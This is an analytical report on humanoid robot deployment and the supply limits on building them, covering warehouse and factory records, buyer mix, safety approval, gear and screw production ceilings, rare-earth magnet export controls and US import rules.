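Digit, a two-legged robot made by the American company Agility, has the longest record. It has worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites (site count from Quartz, 2026). Its best-known job is at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where it lifts plastic totes from wheeled robots onto conveyors.

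Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reported in November 2025, 17 months after GXO signed a commercial agreement, that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes. That averages about 200 totes a day, which is modest for a warehouse, though the rate per robot depends on how many robots shared the work and for how long. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* cites Agility's figure of about 98 percent accuracy.

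A robot that runs for *r* minutes per minute of charging can work for at most *r*/(*r* + 1) of the time. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives a run-to-charge ratio of 2:1 for Agility's current model, Digit 4, which limits it to 16 hours of work in 24. Digit 5, which Agility expects to offer to its first customers in the first half of 2027, should run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge. At that 10:1 ratio it could work for almost 22 hours a day, so 100 of the new robots could work as many hours as 136 of the old ones.

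Factories can also rotate robots. Figure's package sorters took turns at the conveyor because each had to recharge after three or four hours, according to AI Directory. Rotation keeps the station running but takes more machines. At Digit 4's ratio, a customer needs three robots to keep two stations busy around the clock.

Working longer or faster raises a robot's output only if there is more work for it to do. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Digit that feeds machine parts into an industrial washer at a South Carolina factory owned by the supplier Schaeffler. Agility's chief business officer says the robot delivers parts faster than the washer can clean them. The washer therefore limits output there, and giving the robot a stronger motor or a better controller would not raise it.

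Companies publish least about repairs. Xinhua lists durability, heat and component life among the difficulties of continuous operation but gives no failure rates. In one of the longer Chinese runs, eight robots from AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, worked day and night for six days beside a tablet production line, according to Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*. Six days is too short to wear out a gearbox, though it is long enough to expose overheating and bad software.

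### Who buys the robots

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100, by the research firm Smart Analytics Global, to about 25,000, by its competitor IDC. A third firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months (Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026)). Far fewer do productive work. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand did real jobs. Most of the others provided entertainment.

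Universities and research institutes supplied nearly three quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Ai mua robot hình người Trung Quốc nhiều nhất?*. Training centres, where people teleoperate robots to record demonstrations, are another large group of buyers. China had more than 90 such centres open or under construction by June 2026. Training centres bought 45 percent of the Kuavo robots that Leju sold in 2025. Georg Stieler, an analyst who advises Chinese robot companies, thinks they may take 50 to 70 percent of all humanoids shipped in 2026.

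Government policy supports part of this demand. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* reports that Chinese customers bought 78 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, and that IDC considers state-founded "robot schools" one of the main reasons. A separate government programme aims to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

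According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent of shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. This may not contradict Stieler's estimate, since a training centre that teaches factory tasks could count as industrial and a theme park as commercial. Counterpoint attributes third-quarter growth mainly to services such as shops, amusement parks and public transport. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of Chinese parks by the end of the year. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily use in pharmacies, while most projects in factories and warehouses remain experimental.

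In 2026, then, there were more humanoid robots than useful jobs for them. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race* (DIGITIMES), concludes that mass production in China is outpacing proven demand, and Denain and Rivière judge that most purchases are for research and marketing. But robots with strong, durable hands may still be scarce, even if there is a surplus of robots that can dance or greet visitors. The surplus would also end if controllers improved quickly, because factories could then order far more robots than manufacturers now build.

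Humanoids also compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

AgiBot has proposed a measure of robthe work robots do that multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. This is close to the identity for physical output, and it would not count robots in storage or hours under teleoperation.

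### Safety approval

Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026) argues that the safety fence is the biggest obstacle to humanoids at work, ahead of limits in intelligence or dexterity. Agility has so far run Digit inside closed-off work areas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) explains that these areas protect employees from the robot's movements and from the risk that it loses its balance.

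A walking robot is harder to approve than a fixed arm because it has to balance. An arm can usually stop safely when a safety switch cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls over without power, and Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms. Its designers have therefore made it able to move out of the way, stop or sit down when a person comes too close. A separate safety controller can trigger these responses even if the main software fails to.

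Digit 4 has passed an independent evaluation against American workplace-safety standards on a customer's production line, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler*. ISO 25785-1, the first international safety standard for humanoids, is still in preparation. Until regulators and insurers can rely on such a standard, each customer has to settle separately where a robot may work.

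But Koetsier's claim goes too far. Agility is selling a robot whose main advantage is that it needs no fence, and the records from ZhaoFeng and Aitu show humanoids that would be slow with or without one. A fence mainly limits which jobs a robot can do, because it keeps the robot away from stations where people have to come and go. It also takes up floor space and weakens the case for buying a humanoid, which rests partly on the robot fitting into a building designed for people.

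### Cars, drones and robot vacuums

The hardware for some machines has long been plentiful, so something else must limit what they do. Carmakers build tens of millions of cars a year, and people can already drive them well. A driverless taxi needs extra sensors and computers, but its steering, brakes and motor are ordinary. Waymo, an American company, runs a paid driverless taxi service in several cities, and its taxis have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the company's own comparisons.

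Even so, on November 11, 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, so a few cars' mistakes kept the whole fleet off freeways, though it continued to run on city streets. Shared software makes such fleet-wide restrictions more likely, because every car with the same controller may make the same mistake. Better software might have prevented the ban, which building more cars would not have reversed.

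Drones are also plentiful, at about 16 million a year, but their small batteries limit how far they can fly and how much they can carry. Aviation authorities in many countries have also long required a pilot to keep a drone in sight unless the operator obtains special permission, so one person can supervise only a few aircraft, however well they fly themselves.

Robot vacuums, which make up most of the 33 million wheeled robots built each year, do not need such permission. Most have no arm to pick up a sock and cannot climb stairs, and better software would not change that. A second vacuum in the same flat would add almost nothing, because the first can already keep the floor clean.

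The records of these machines do not establish what limits humanoids. Driving and flying mean avoiding contact with objects, while most manual work consists of contact, which is where robot hands and touch sensors are weakest. The comparison is also biased because it draws on machines that succeeded. Manufacturers made vacuums and drones by the million because simple, cheap bodies were good enough for jobs that people wanted done. This does not show that a body with 20 to 40 main actuators and two working hands can become as plentiful.

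## Counting parts: which components would run out first

Humanoids can become as common as drones or robot vacuums only if manufacturers can get enough gearboxes, screws, motors and sensors. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots manufacturers could build with the world's current output of each part. They started from the number of robots factories built in 2025 and how fast that number had been doubling since 2022.

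| Robot type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Industry figures support the estimates for arms and wheeled robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. It forecasts 806,000 for 2029, a rate at which annual installations would double about every nine years. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports sales of 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, based on a sample of suppliers.

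Denain and Rivière trust the humanoid trend least, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They consider quadrupeds a better guide. Companies buy them for inspection and security work, and Chinese makers now sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90 percent less than Boston Dynamics charges.

Humanoid production has still kept growing almost as fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 shipments for the year, about three times the 2025 total, or a doubling roughly every seven months. The firm counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, as many as in all of 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Other forecasts are higher. WAM's *China humanoid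 makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites about 60,000, from Smart Analytics Global, and The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* cites 90,000, from Bank of America.

### Why counts of humanoids differ

Estimates for 2025 range from 7,000 to about 18,000 humanoids. The lowest comes from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and sold for commercial or professional work. This excludes research and entertainment robots, and small models such as Unitree's popular G1. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same total as Epoch AI, so the two may not be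 independent. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 shipments by Chinese makers alone, which is more than Omdia's worldwide estimate. It puts the Chinese share at about eight in ten, which implies a worldwide total of about 18,000.

Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots with a human-like torso on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Wheeled robots have no hips, knees or ankles, so they need fewer large gearboxes and screws than legged ones.

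Counterpoint's count of robot shipments probably excludes robots that makers keep for themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week by August and using most of them for its own testing, training and data collection. At that rate, Tesla would build 800 in about a month. The smallest of Counterpoint's top five makers shipped about 800 in the whole third quarter, yet Tesla is not on the list. Excluding these robots may be one reason why Smart Analytics Global gives China 97 percent of shipments, while TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China will have nearly 70 percent of 2026 production.

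### Dividing supply by need

A part's component ceiling is its annual world output divided by the number each robot needs. The part with the lowest ceiling would run out first. Denain and Rivière use a fairly simple humanoid with six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year and two million cycloidal ones:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

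2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Strain wave gears set a higher ceiling on robot production. Factories make about 12 million a year, enough for a million humanoids that use 12 each. The table gives the ceilings for these and other parts.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Multiple of 2025 humanoid output | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 | None needed |
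| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 63 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 78 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 78 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 94 | None needed |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 156 | None needed |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 234 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 284 | 10,000,000 |

By this count, reducers do not yet limit humanoid production. The 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects for 2026 would need 300,000 planetary reducers (10% of world output) and 600,000 strain wave gears (5%).

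Manufacturers cannot reach the ceilings for both humanoids and quadrupeds, because the two kinds of robot use the same parts. The quadruped ceiling implies four planetary reducers per robot. Half a million quadrupeds would therefore use two million reducers and leave one million, enough for only about 167,000 humanoids.

Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from running out because other industries already buy them in enormous numbers. Factories make about seven billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids with five each would take 0.07 percent of them. Battery makers produce about two billion kilowatt-hours of capacity a year, and a million humanoids with two kilowatt-hours each would take 0.1 percent of that. Manufacturers make tens of billions of bearings a year, so a million robots would take less than one percent of them even at a hundred bearings each.

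### How far to trust the ceilings

These calculations assume that all of a part's output goes to one type of robot, but other customers, such as makers of industrial arms, will keep buying. Calypso Research estimates in *Humanoid Robotics*, a newsletter for investors, that a typical six-jointed arm has four to six strain wave gears. If all 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 had that many, they would have used 2.4 to 3.6 million gears, leaving enough for 700,000 to 800,000 humanoids instead of a million.

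The output figures are uncertain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and supply data are poor. Denain and Rivière suspect that their production figures for motors, roller screws, torque sensors and encoders are too low, which would make the true ceilings higher.

For strain wave gears, Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity could instead be too high. Calypso Research's base case for 2026 has humanoid makers buying about 480,000 of them. Its optimistic case is roughly double that and would take 40 percent of world capacity, which implies a capacity of about 2.4 million, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure. That seems low, since industrial arms alone could use that many, but heavy arms often have cycloidal reducers in their larger joints, so the lower figure could still be right.

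The number of gears per robot varies too. Calypso Research counts about 5 strain wave gears in small Unitree humanoids and 14 in Optimus. The table shows how the ceiling changes with both assumptions.

| Strain wave gears per robot | Ceiling at 12 million gears a year | Ceiling at 2.4 million gears a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (small Unitree models) | 2,400,000 | 480,000 |
| 12 (Epoch AI's humanoid) | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
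| 14 (Optimus) | 860,000 | 170,000 |

The highest ceiling is 14 times the lowest. If the lower supply figure is right, strain wave gears would run out before planetary or cycloidal reducers. Even the lowest ceiling is more than three times the shipments expected for 2026, so the world as a whole is not short of reducers today, but the data are too poor to show which type would run out first.

Designers can also avoid a scarce part. Epoch AI's ceiling for quadrupeds implies eight strain wave gears per robot. Calypso Research gives a Chinese price of $250 per gear, so eight would cost $2,000, more than an entire $1,600 quadruped. The cheapest models must therefore use cheaper gearing. Humanoid makers can similarly use quasi-direct drives, though these add weight and heat.

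A part can be plentiful overall but scarce in the grade that robots need. McKinsey finds that the big makers of linear guides, the rails that keep a sliding part straight, have plenty of capacity, but few of their products are compact and durable enough for humanoids. Encoders and motion sensors are also widely available, though not every version responds fast enough to keep a two-legged robot balanced. Production of six-axis force sensors is harder still to scale up, because each sensor needs careful calibration and there is little demand from carmakers and phone makers.

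McKinsey ranks the risks differently from Epoch AI. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale up than strain wave gears, and roller screws the most acute risk of the three, although roller screws have three times the ceiling of cycloidal reducers in Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's ranking shows which parts would run out first if supply stayed as it is, while McKinsey's takes into account how hard it is to add more. A part with a high ceiling may therefore eventually hold up production more than one with a low ceiling, if new plants for it take longer to open.

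### What dexterous hands change

Epoch AI's humanoid has simple hands. Denain and Rivière warn that more complex hands could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. Their example is Optimus, which they say has roughly 50 actuators per hand, but that figure appears to be the total for both hands. McKinsey lists 50 actuators in the hands. The Tesla fan site TeslaMagz describes a patent filing with 25 actuators in each forearm, or 50 in total. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* assigns 23 of each forearm's actuators to the hand and two to the wrist.

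The corrected figure still supports the warning. Epoch AI's humanoid has 22 reducers. Adding one for each hand actuator would raise the total to 72 (3.3 times as many) if the two hands had 50 actuators between them, or to 122 (5.5 times as many) if each hand had 50.

The effect on the ceiling depends on which gears the hands use. In the worst case, all 50 hand actuators would need planetary reducers from the present supply. Each robot would then need 56 instead of six, and the ceiling would fall from 500,000 to about 54,000 robots a year, close to what the world is already building. The actual ceiling could be higher, because finger gearboxes are much smaller than those in hips and thighs and may come from different factories. Some hand actuators may also use small screws instead. The ceiling therefore depends on capacity for miniature gears and screws, which Epoch AI's table does not list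 separately.

Not every robot needs such hands. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come largely from warehouses and light manufacturing, where simple grippers can do much of the work. As controllers improve at using these grippers, robots may need fewer gears.

Tesla's experience suggests that assembling hands can be a problem long before gears run out. Each hand and forearm contains more than 100 screws and other small parts, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, which summarises a report by The Information. Workers still do much of the assembly manually, and automated equipment sometimes misaligns the parts, so some robots need repairs after assembly. Some touch sensors have also failed, and Tesla is developing a replaceable glove that contains them so that a faulty sensor does not require a whole new hand.

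In October, Tesla postponed customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to problems with hands, durability and AI. A production ceiling based on component supply cannot predict delays like this, because it leaves out how many working hands a factory can make from the parts.

Gear supply would matter at the scale Tesla eventually wants. Its long-term target of 20,000 robots a week is just over a million a year. At 14 strain wave gears each, those robots would need 14.6 million gears a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate of current world supply.

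### The machines that make gears and screws

Suppliers need more machine tools to make more reducers and roller screws. A gear may pass through several machines that turn the blank, cut the teeth and grind them to their final shape. EMAG's *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast* lists different machines for these steps and for different gearbox parts, so a supplier that adds only grinders may still be short of cutting machines.

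Screw threads need specialised grinders. The Junker Group, a German manufacturer, sells machines that grind the awkward internal threads of long, narrow nuts, including threads less than 10 millimetres across. Calypso Research reports that most thread grinders come from Germany, Japan and Switzerland, and that Chinese alternatives are at an early stage. The newsletter The Body Problem cites a US government commission's finding that two Japanese firms, Fanuc and Mitsubishi, and Germany's Siemens control 69 percent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machining. China builds most humanoids but still depends on foreign companies for much of the equipment used to make them.

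After a manufacturer receives the machines for a new production line, it must install and qualify them, which means proving that they produce good parts consistently. Calypso Research estimates that this takes years for thread-grinding equipment. For strain wave gears, it estimates that qualifying the steel for the flexible cup alone takes 18 to 24 months, and that a company new to the business needs about five years to reach industrial precision. These estimates come from an investor newsletter that recommends established suppliers as investments, so it has reason to favour them. If the estimates are roughly right, precision machining would take longer to expand than robot assembly, since a Chinese company can build an assembly factory in under a year.

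Denain and Rivière are more optimistic because reducers need accuracy in micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies have already entered the market by investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Calypso Research's own figures support this. The world market share of Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, the original maker of strain wave gears, has fallen from over half to about 35 percent, while China's Green Harmonic charges 30 to 40 percent less.

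Faster methods, such as Schaeffler's plan to press strain wave gears into shape, could reduce the number of machines needed. Pressing would also use over 75 percent less material, according to The Robot Report. Suppose, using invented figures, that the slowest step takes ten minutes per gear on a machine that runs 6,000 hours a year. One machine would process 36,000 gears a year, so a million robots with 12 gears each would need about 333 machines. If pressing cut the step to ten seconds, six machines would be enough. The supplier would no longer have to wait for hundreds of grinders, though the presses need precise tools of their own and other steps could become the slowest.

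There is no equally clear substitute for grinding when making roller screws. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining* compares grinding with turning, rolling and cyclone milling, in which cutters whirl around the thread. A robot maker can also switch to ball screws, which have a higher production ceiling and more suppliers but carry less force in the same space. Tesla's patents suggest it may do this in some joints, according to Calypso Research.

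### How fast suppliers are expanding

Several suppliers are adding capacity before the orders arrive. According to Calypso Research, Green Harmonic is opening a plant in Suzhou that can make 500,000 reducers a year, enough for about 36,000 Optimus robots. The plant would add only 4 percent to Epoch AI's estimate of world output, but about 20 percent to the capacity that Calypso Research's figures imply. Tuopu, a car-parts maker that assembles complete actuators for Tesla, plans to expand to 3.5 million a year, enough for the rotary joints of 250,000 robots. Hiwin, a Taiwanese maker of ball screws and reducers, planned to start selling roller screws in June 2026.

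Carmakers' suppliers, which already know how to make precise parts in large numbers, have also entered the market for robot parts. According to McKinsey, one signed three partnerships for humanoid actuators within five months, and Bosch has agreed to supply parts and make motors for the German company Neura Robotics.

According to McKinsey, many suppliers will not build dedicated production lines without large, predictable orders, but robots remain too expensive to attract those orders because their parts are made in small production runs. As a result, robot makers often have to design their own actuators. Better controllers could make robots useful enough to order in large numbers, so progress in software may increase the supply of gears more than any change in the gear industry itself.

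Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums, in line with suppliers' current plans. If much more capable robots caused demand to surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold. For the same simple humanoid, the ceiling would change as follows.

| Reducer output compared with today | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Today | 500,000 |
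| 2 times, by 2028 | 1 million |
| 4 times, by 2030 | 2 million |
| 10 to 30 times, after a surge in demand | 5 to 15 million |

These are upper limits on production, not forecasts. Reaching them would also require new assembly plants and enough buyers.

Quadrupling capacity by 2030 would not keep pace with the present growth in humanoids. If shipments kept tripling every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would reach 450,000 in 2028 and 1.35 million in 2029. They would pass today's ceiling soon after 2028, and expansion at the minimum rate would delay a shortage by only about a year. Calypso Research also expects a shortage, with 2028 demand for strain wave gears reaching about three times present capacity in its base case and 13 times in its optimistic one. Both calculations assume that robot makers can sell all those robots, and suppliers would probably expand faster if they expected such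 orders.

### Why the most expensive part may not be the scarcest

Some of the case for actuators as the binding constraint rests on their cost, but an expensive part can be easy to get, and a missing sensor worth a few dollars can stop a production line. humanoid.guide (2026) calls actuators the decisive subsystem partly because they take the largest share of spending on parts, which McKinsey puts at 40 to 60 percent.

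Joint actuators' share of the cost also depends on what else is in the robot. Humanoid's *BOM Costs* cites estimates by the research firm Interact Analysis that they make up over half the cost of parts in simple humanoids but only a little over 30 percent in complex ones with dexterous hands and advanced sensors. The share is lower because the other parts of complex robots cost more, not because these robots need fewer joint actuators, so a lower share doesn't mean the actuators are easier to obtain.

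Actuators also combine scarce and plentiful parts. The ceiling for servo motors is nine times that for planetary reducers, and electric car makers already buy similar motors and drive electronics in large numbers. The parts that might run short are mainly the gears, screws, force sensors and the rare-earth magnets inside the motors. The supply of these magnets depends heavily on China.

Prices give a more direct sign of scarcity. A shortage of reducers should raise their price, but Chinese suppliers are undercutting Japanese ones, and Calypso Research expects the price of a Chinese strain wave gear to fall from about $250 in 2026 to $180 in 2028, even though it predicts that demand will outgrow today's capacity. Roller screws are more likely to run short. Calypso prices them at $1,350 to $2,700 each, so the 14 in an Optimus would cost $18,900 to $37,800, compared with about $3,500 for its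 14 strain wave gears.

For now, the price of actuators probably limits the number of robots more than their scarcity does. McKinsey puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, while the industry's long-term target is below $20,000. With actuators making up half the cost, getting them for free would reduce the parts cost to $15,000 at the lower end of that range and $75,000 at the upper end.

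## When supply is interrupted: magnets and trade restrictions

Component ceilings assume that a robot maker can buy any part the world produces. That assumption failed for rare-earth magnets, which are used in most robots' motors, in April 2025, when China began requiring export licences for many of them. Tesla, which relied on exported magnets, ran short within weeks, while Chinese robot makers could still buy them at home.

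### Why small motors need rare-earth magnets

A stronger magnet gives a motor more torque for each ampere of current. Neodymium magnets, made from an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, are the strongest sold in quantity. Ferrite magnets, the cheap ceramic kind used in loudspeakers, contain no rare earths, but their field is about a third as strong.

If the example joint from the discussion of motor physics, with its 50:1 gearbox, used ferrite magnets and nothing else changed, its motor would produce a third of the torque from the same current. It would need three times the current to hold the same load and would heat up nine times as fast. Tripling the gear ratio would restore the holding torque but make the rotor's effective inertia at the joint nine times larger.

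| Magnets and gearing | Quarter turn at the same current (s) | Heat when holding a load (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium, 50:1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ferrite, 50:1 | 0.43 | 9 |
| Ferrite, 150:1 | 0.56 | 1 |

A designer could instead make the ferrite motor about three times as large, which might fit in a wheeled base but would not fit in a forearm. Motors without permanent magnets have a similar problem because they must create the whole field with current, which takes extra copper and produces extra heat.

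A hot neodymium magnet can permanently lose part of its strength, especially when a surge of current in the motor's windings creates an opposing magnetic field. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium, both heavy rare earths, makes the magnet more resistant to this loss. Robot motors need this protection because they overheat easily and draw their largest currents in bursts. A motor that stays cool can do without heavy rare earths, so better cooling, or a controller trained to spread heat across the joints, could reduce the need for them.

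### How much magnet a robot needs and where it comes from

If each of a humanoid's 28 body actuators contains 50 to 100 grams of magnet (an assumed range, not a measured one), the robot would need 1.4 to 2.8 kilograms, and a million robots would need 1,400 to 2,800 tonnes. World output of neodymium magnets is about 200,000 tonnes a year, so a million humanoids would take about one percent of a year's worth.

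Nearly all of that output comes from China. According to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*, China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths and has about 90 percent of the capacity to process them for magnets. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share at 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of magnet production, but doesn't name a source.

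If 6 percent of magnets are made outside China, that is roughly 12,000 tonnes, enough for four to nine million humanoids a year if robots got all of it. This is well above the limit that gearboxes set. But if China stopped exporting altogether, makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons would compete for the same 12,000 tonnes, and some of the factories that make these magnets depend on metal refined in China.

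Robot makers could afford to pay high prices for magnets. At $500 a kilogram, 2.8 kilograms of magnets would cost $1,400, less than 5 percent of the total parts cost even for a robot with only $30,000 of parts. A shortage would therefore hurt robot makers mainly if they could not get magnets at any price, as can happen when a licence is refused.

### China's export licences, from April 2025 to the end of 2026

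In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, China put seven rare earths on its export-control list. Neodymium was not among them, but dysprosium and terbium were, so the rule covered magnets that contained either. Exports were still allowed, but exporters had to apply for a licence, and the government wanted to know who would use the goods.

On an earnings call the same month, on April 22, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said a "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus, according to Today Headline's *Tesla’s Optimus humanoid robot hit by China’s rare earth export controls*. Musk said China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military purpose, and that Tesla hoped for a licence. Investors expected Chinese companies to benefit. 聯合新聞網 reported that after the call, shares in the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech rose by more than 10 percent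 and those in the magnet maker JL Mag by 10 percent.

In October 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), or Announcement 61, extended the licensing requirement to trade between other countries. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. They would also need permission to export listed materials produced outside China with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology.

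A companion notice, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025), restricted exports of rare-earth processing equipment, including kilns for roasting ore and tanks for separating one rare earth from another. Together, the two rules would have made it harder to build a magnet industry outside China and to sell its magnets.

China soon suspended these rules. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, and the United States agreed to delay an export rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). On November 7, China's Ministry of Commerce suspended six October notices until November 10, 2026, in *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025). This halted the expansion of the controls but left in place the April licence rule that had held up Tesla.

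China extended its suspension of the new rare earth controls by only two months, the day before it was due to expire (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Two weeks later, it also extended its suspension of a separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Only some of these measures affect magnets, though news reports often group them all as "critical minerals".

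| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences of April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | In force |
| Expansion of October 2025 | More rare earths, processing equipment, some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| US ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
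| Ban on military users in the US | Goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

The wider trade truce also expires on January 10. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, stresses in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has extended a pause but kept its system of controls. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond.

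### What the shortage did to Optimus

In October 2026 Musk said the curbs had set the programme back by "like two or three months", and Tesla "had robots with no arms", according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot* (2026). The arms were affected because their motors have to be as small as possible, which leaves the least room for a weaker magnet.

The missing arms suggest that Tesla could not redesign its smallest motors quickly. They also show how a shortage of one input can prevent useful work without stopping assembly, since an otherwise complete humanoid cannot load a machine without arms. The length of the delay is less certain because it is Musk's own estimate, made a year and a half later. Tesla was also still developing the rest of the robot, so other problems might have taken up some of those months anyway.

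World output of humanoids kept growing rapidly, and Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than a thousand robots in 2025, according to TrendForce. The licences therefore had far more effect on who could build robots than on the total number built.

*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian report on Tesla's third-quarter earnings call, lists limited supplies of Chinese magnets and the robot's hands among the project's still unresolved difficulties. Musk's stated remedy is to make all the parts in the United States. But in September 2026 Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce parts for Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

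Robot makers may be able to avoid the licences by buying finished parts from China. The law firm Pillsbury notes that electronic components made by further processing magnets need no Chinese export licence. If a complete motor or actuator qualifies, a Chinese supplier could ship one to California more easily than the magnets inside it. This would keep robots in production but make Tesla more dependent on China.

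### American restrictions on imported robots

The United States has restricted trade on the import side. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can sell them in the country, and new models on the list cannot get it. The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by national-security agencies that such robots could spy on Americans or come under a foreign government's remote control, and that relying on them made supply chains vulnerable. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes an earlier incident in which an intruder reached thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes.

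The rule covers robots that move over the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them. This includes humanoids, quadrupeds, robot vacuums and robot lawnmowers. The rule does not cover fixed industrial arms, drones or road vehicles, although a separate FCC rule restricts foreign drones. It applies regardless of country of origin, to Japanese, South Korean and German robots as well as Chinese ones.

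Under the rule, shops can for now keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using them. The restriction also does not affect federal purchases, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that a waiver allows certain software updates until at least January 1, 2029. The rule's effect will therefore grow as the permitted models age.

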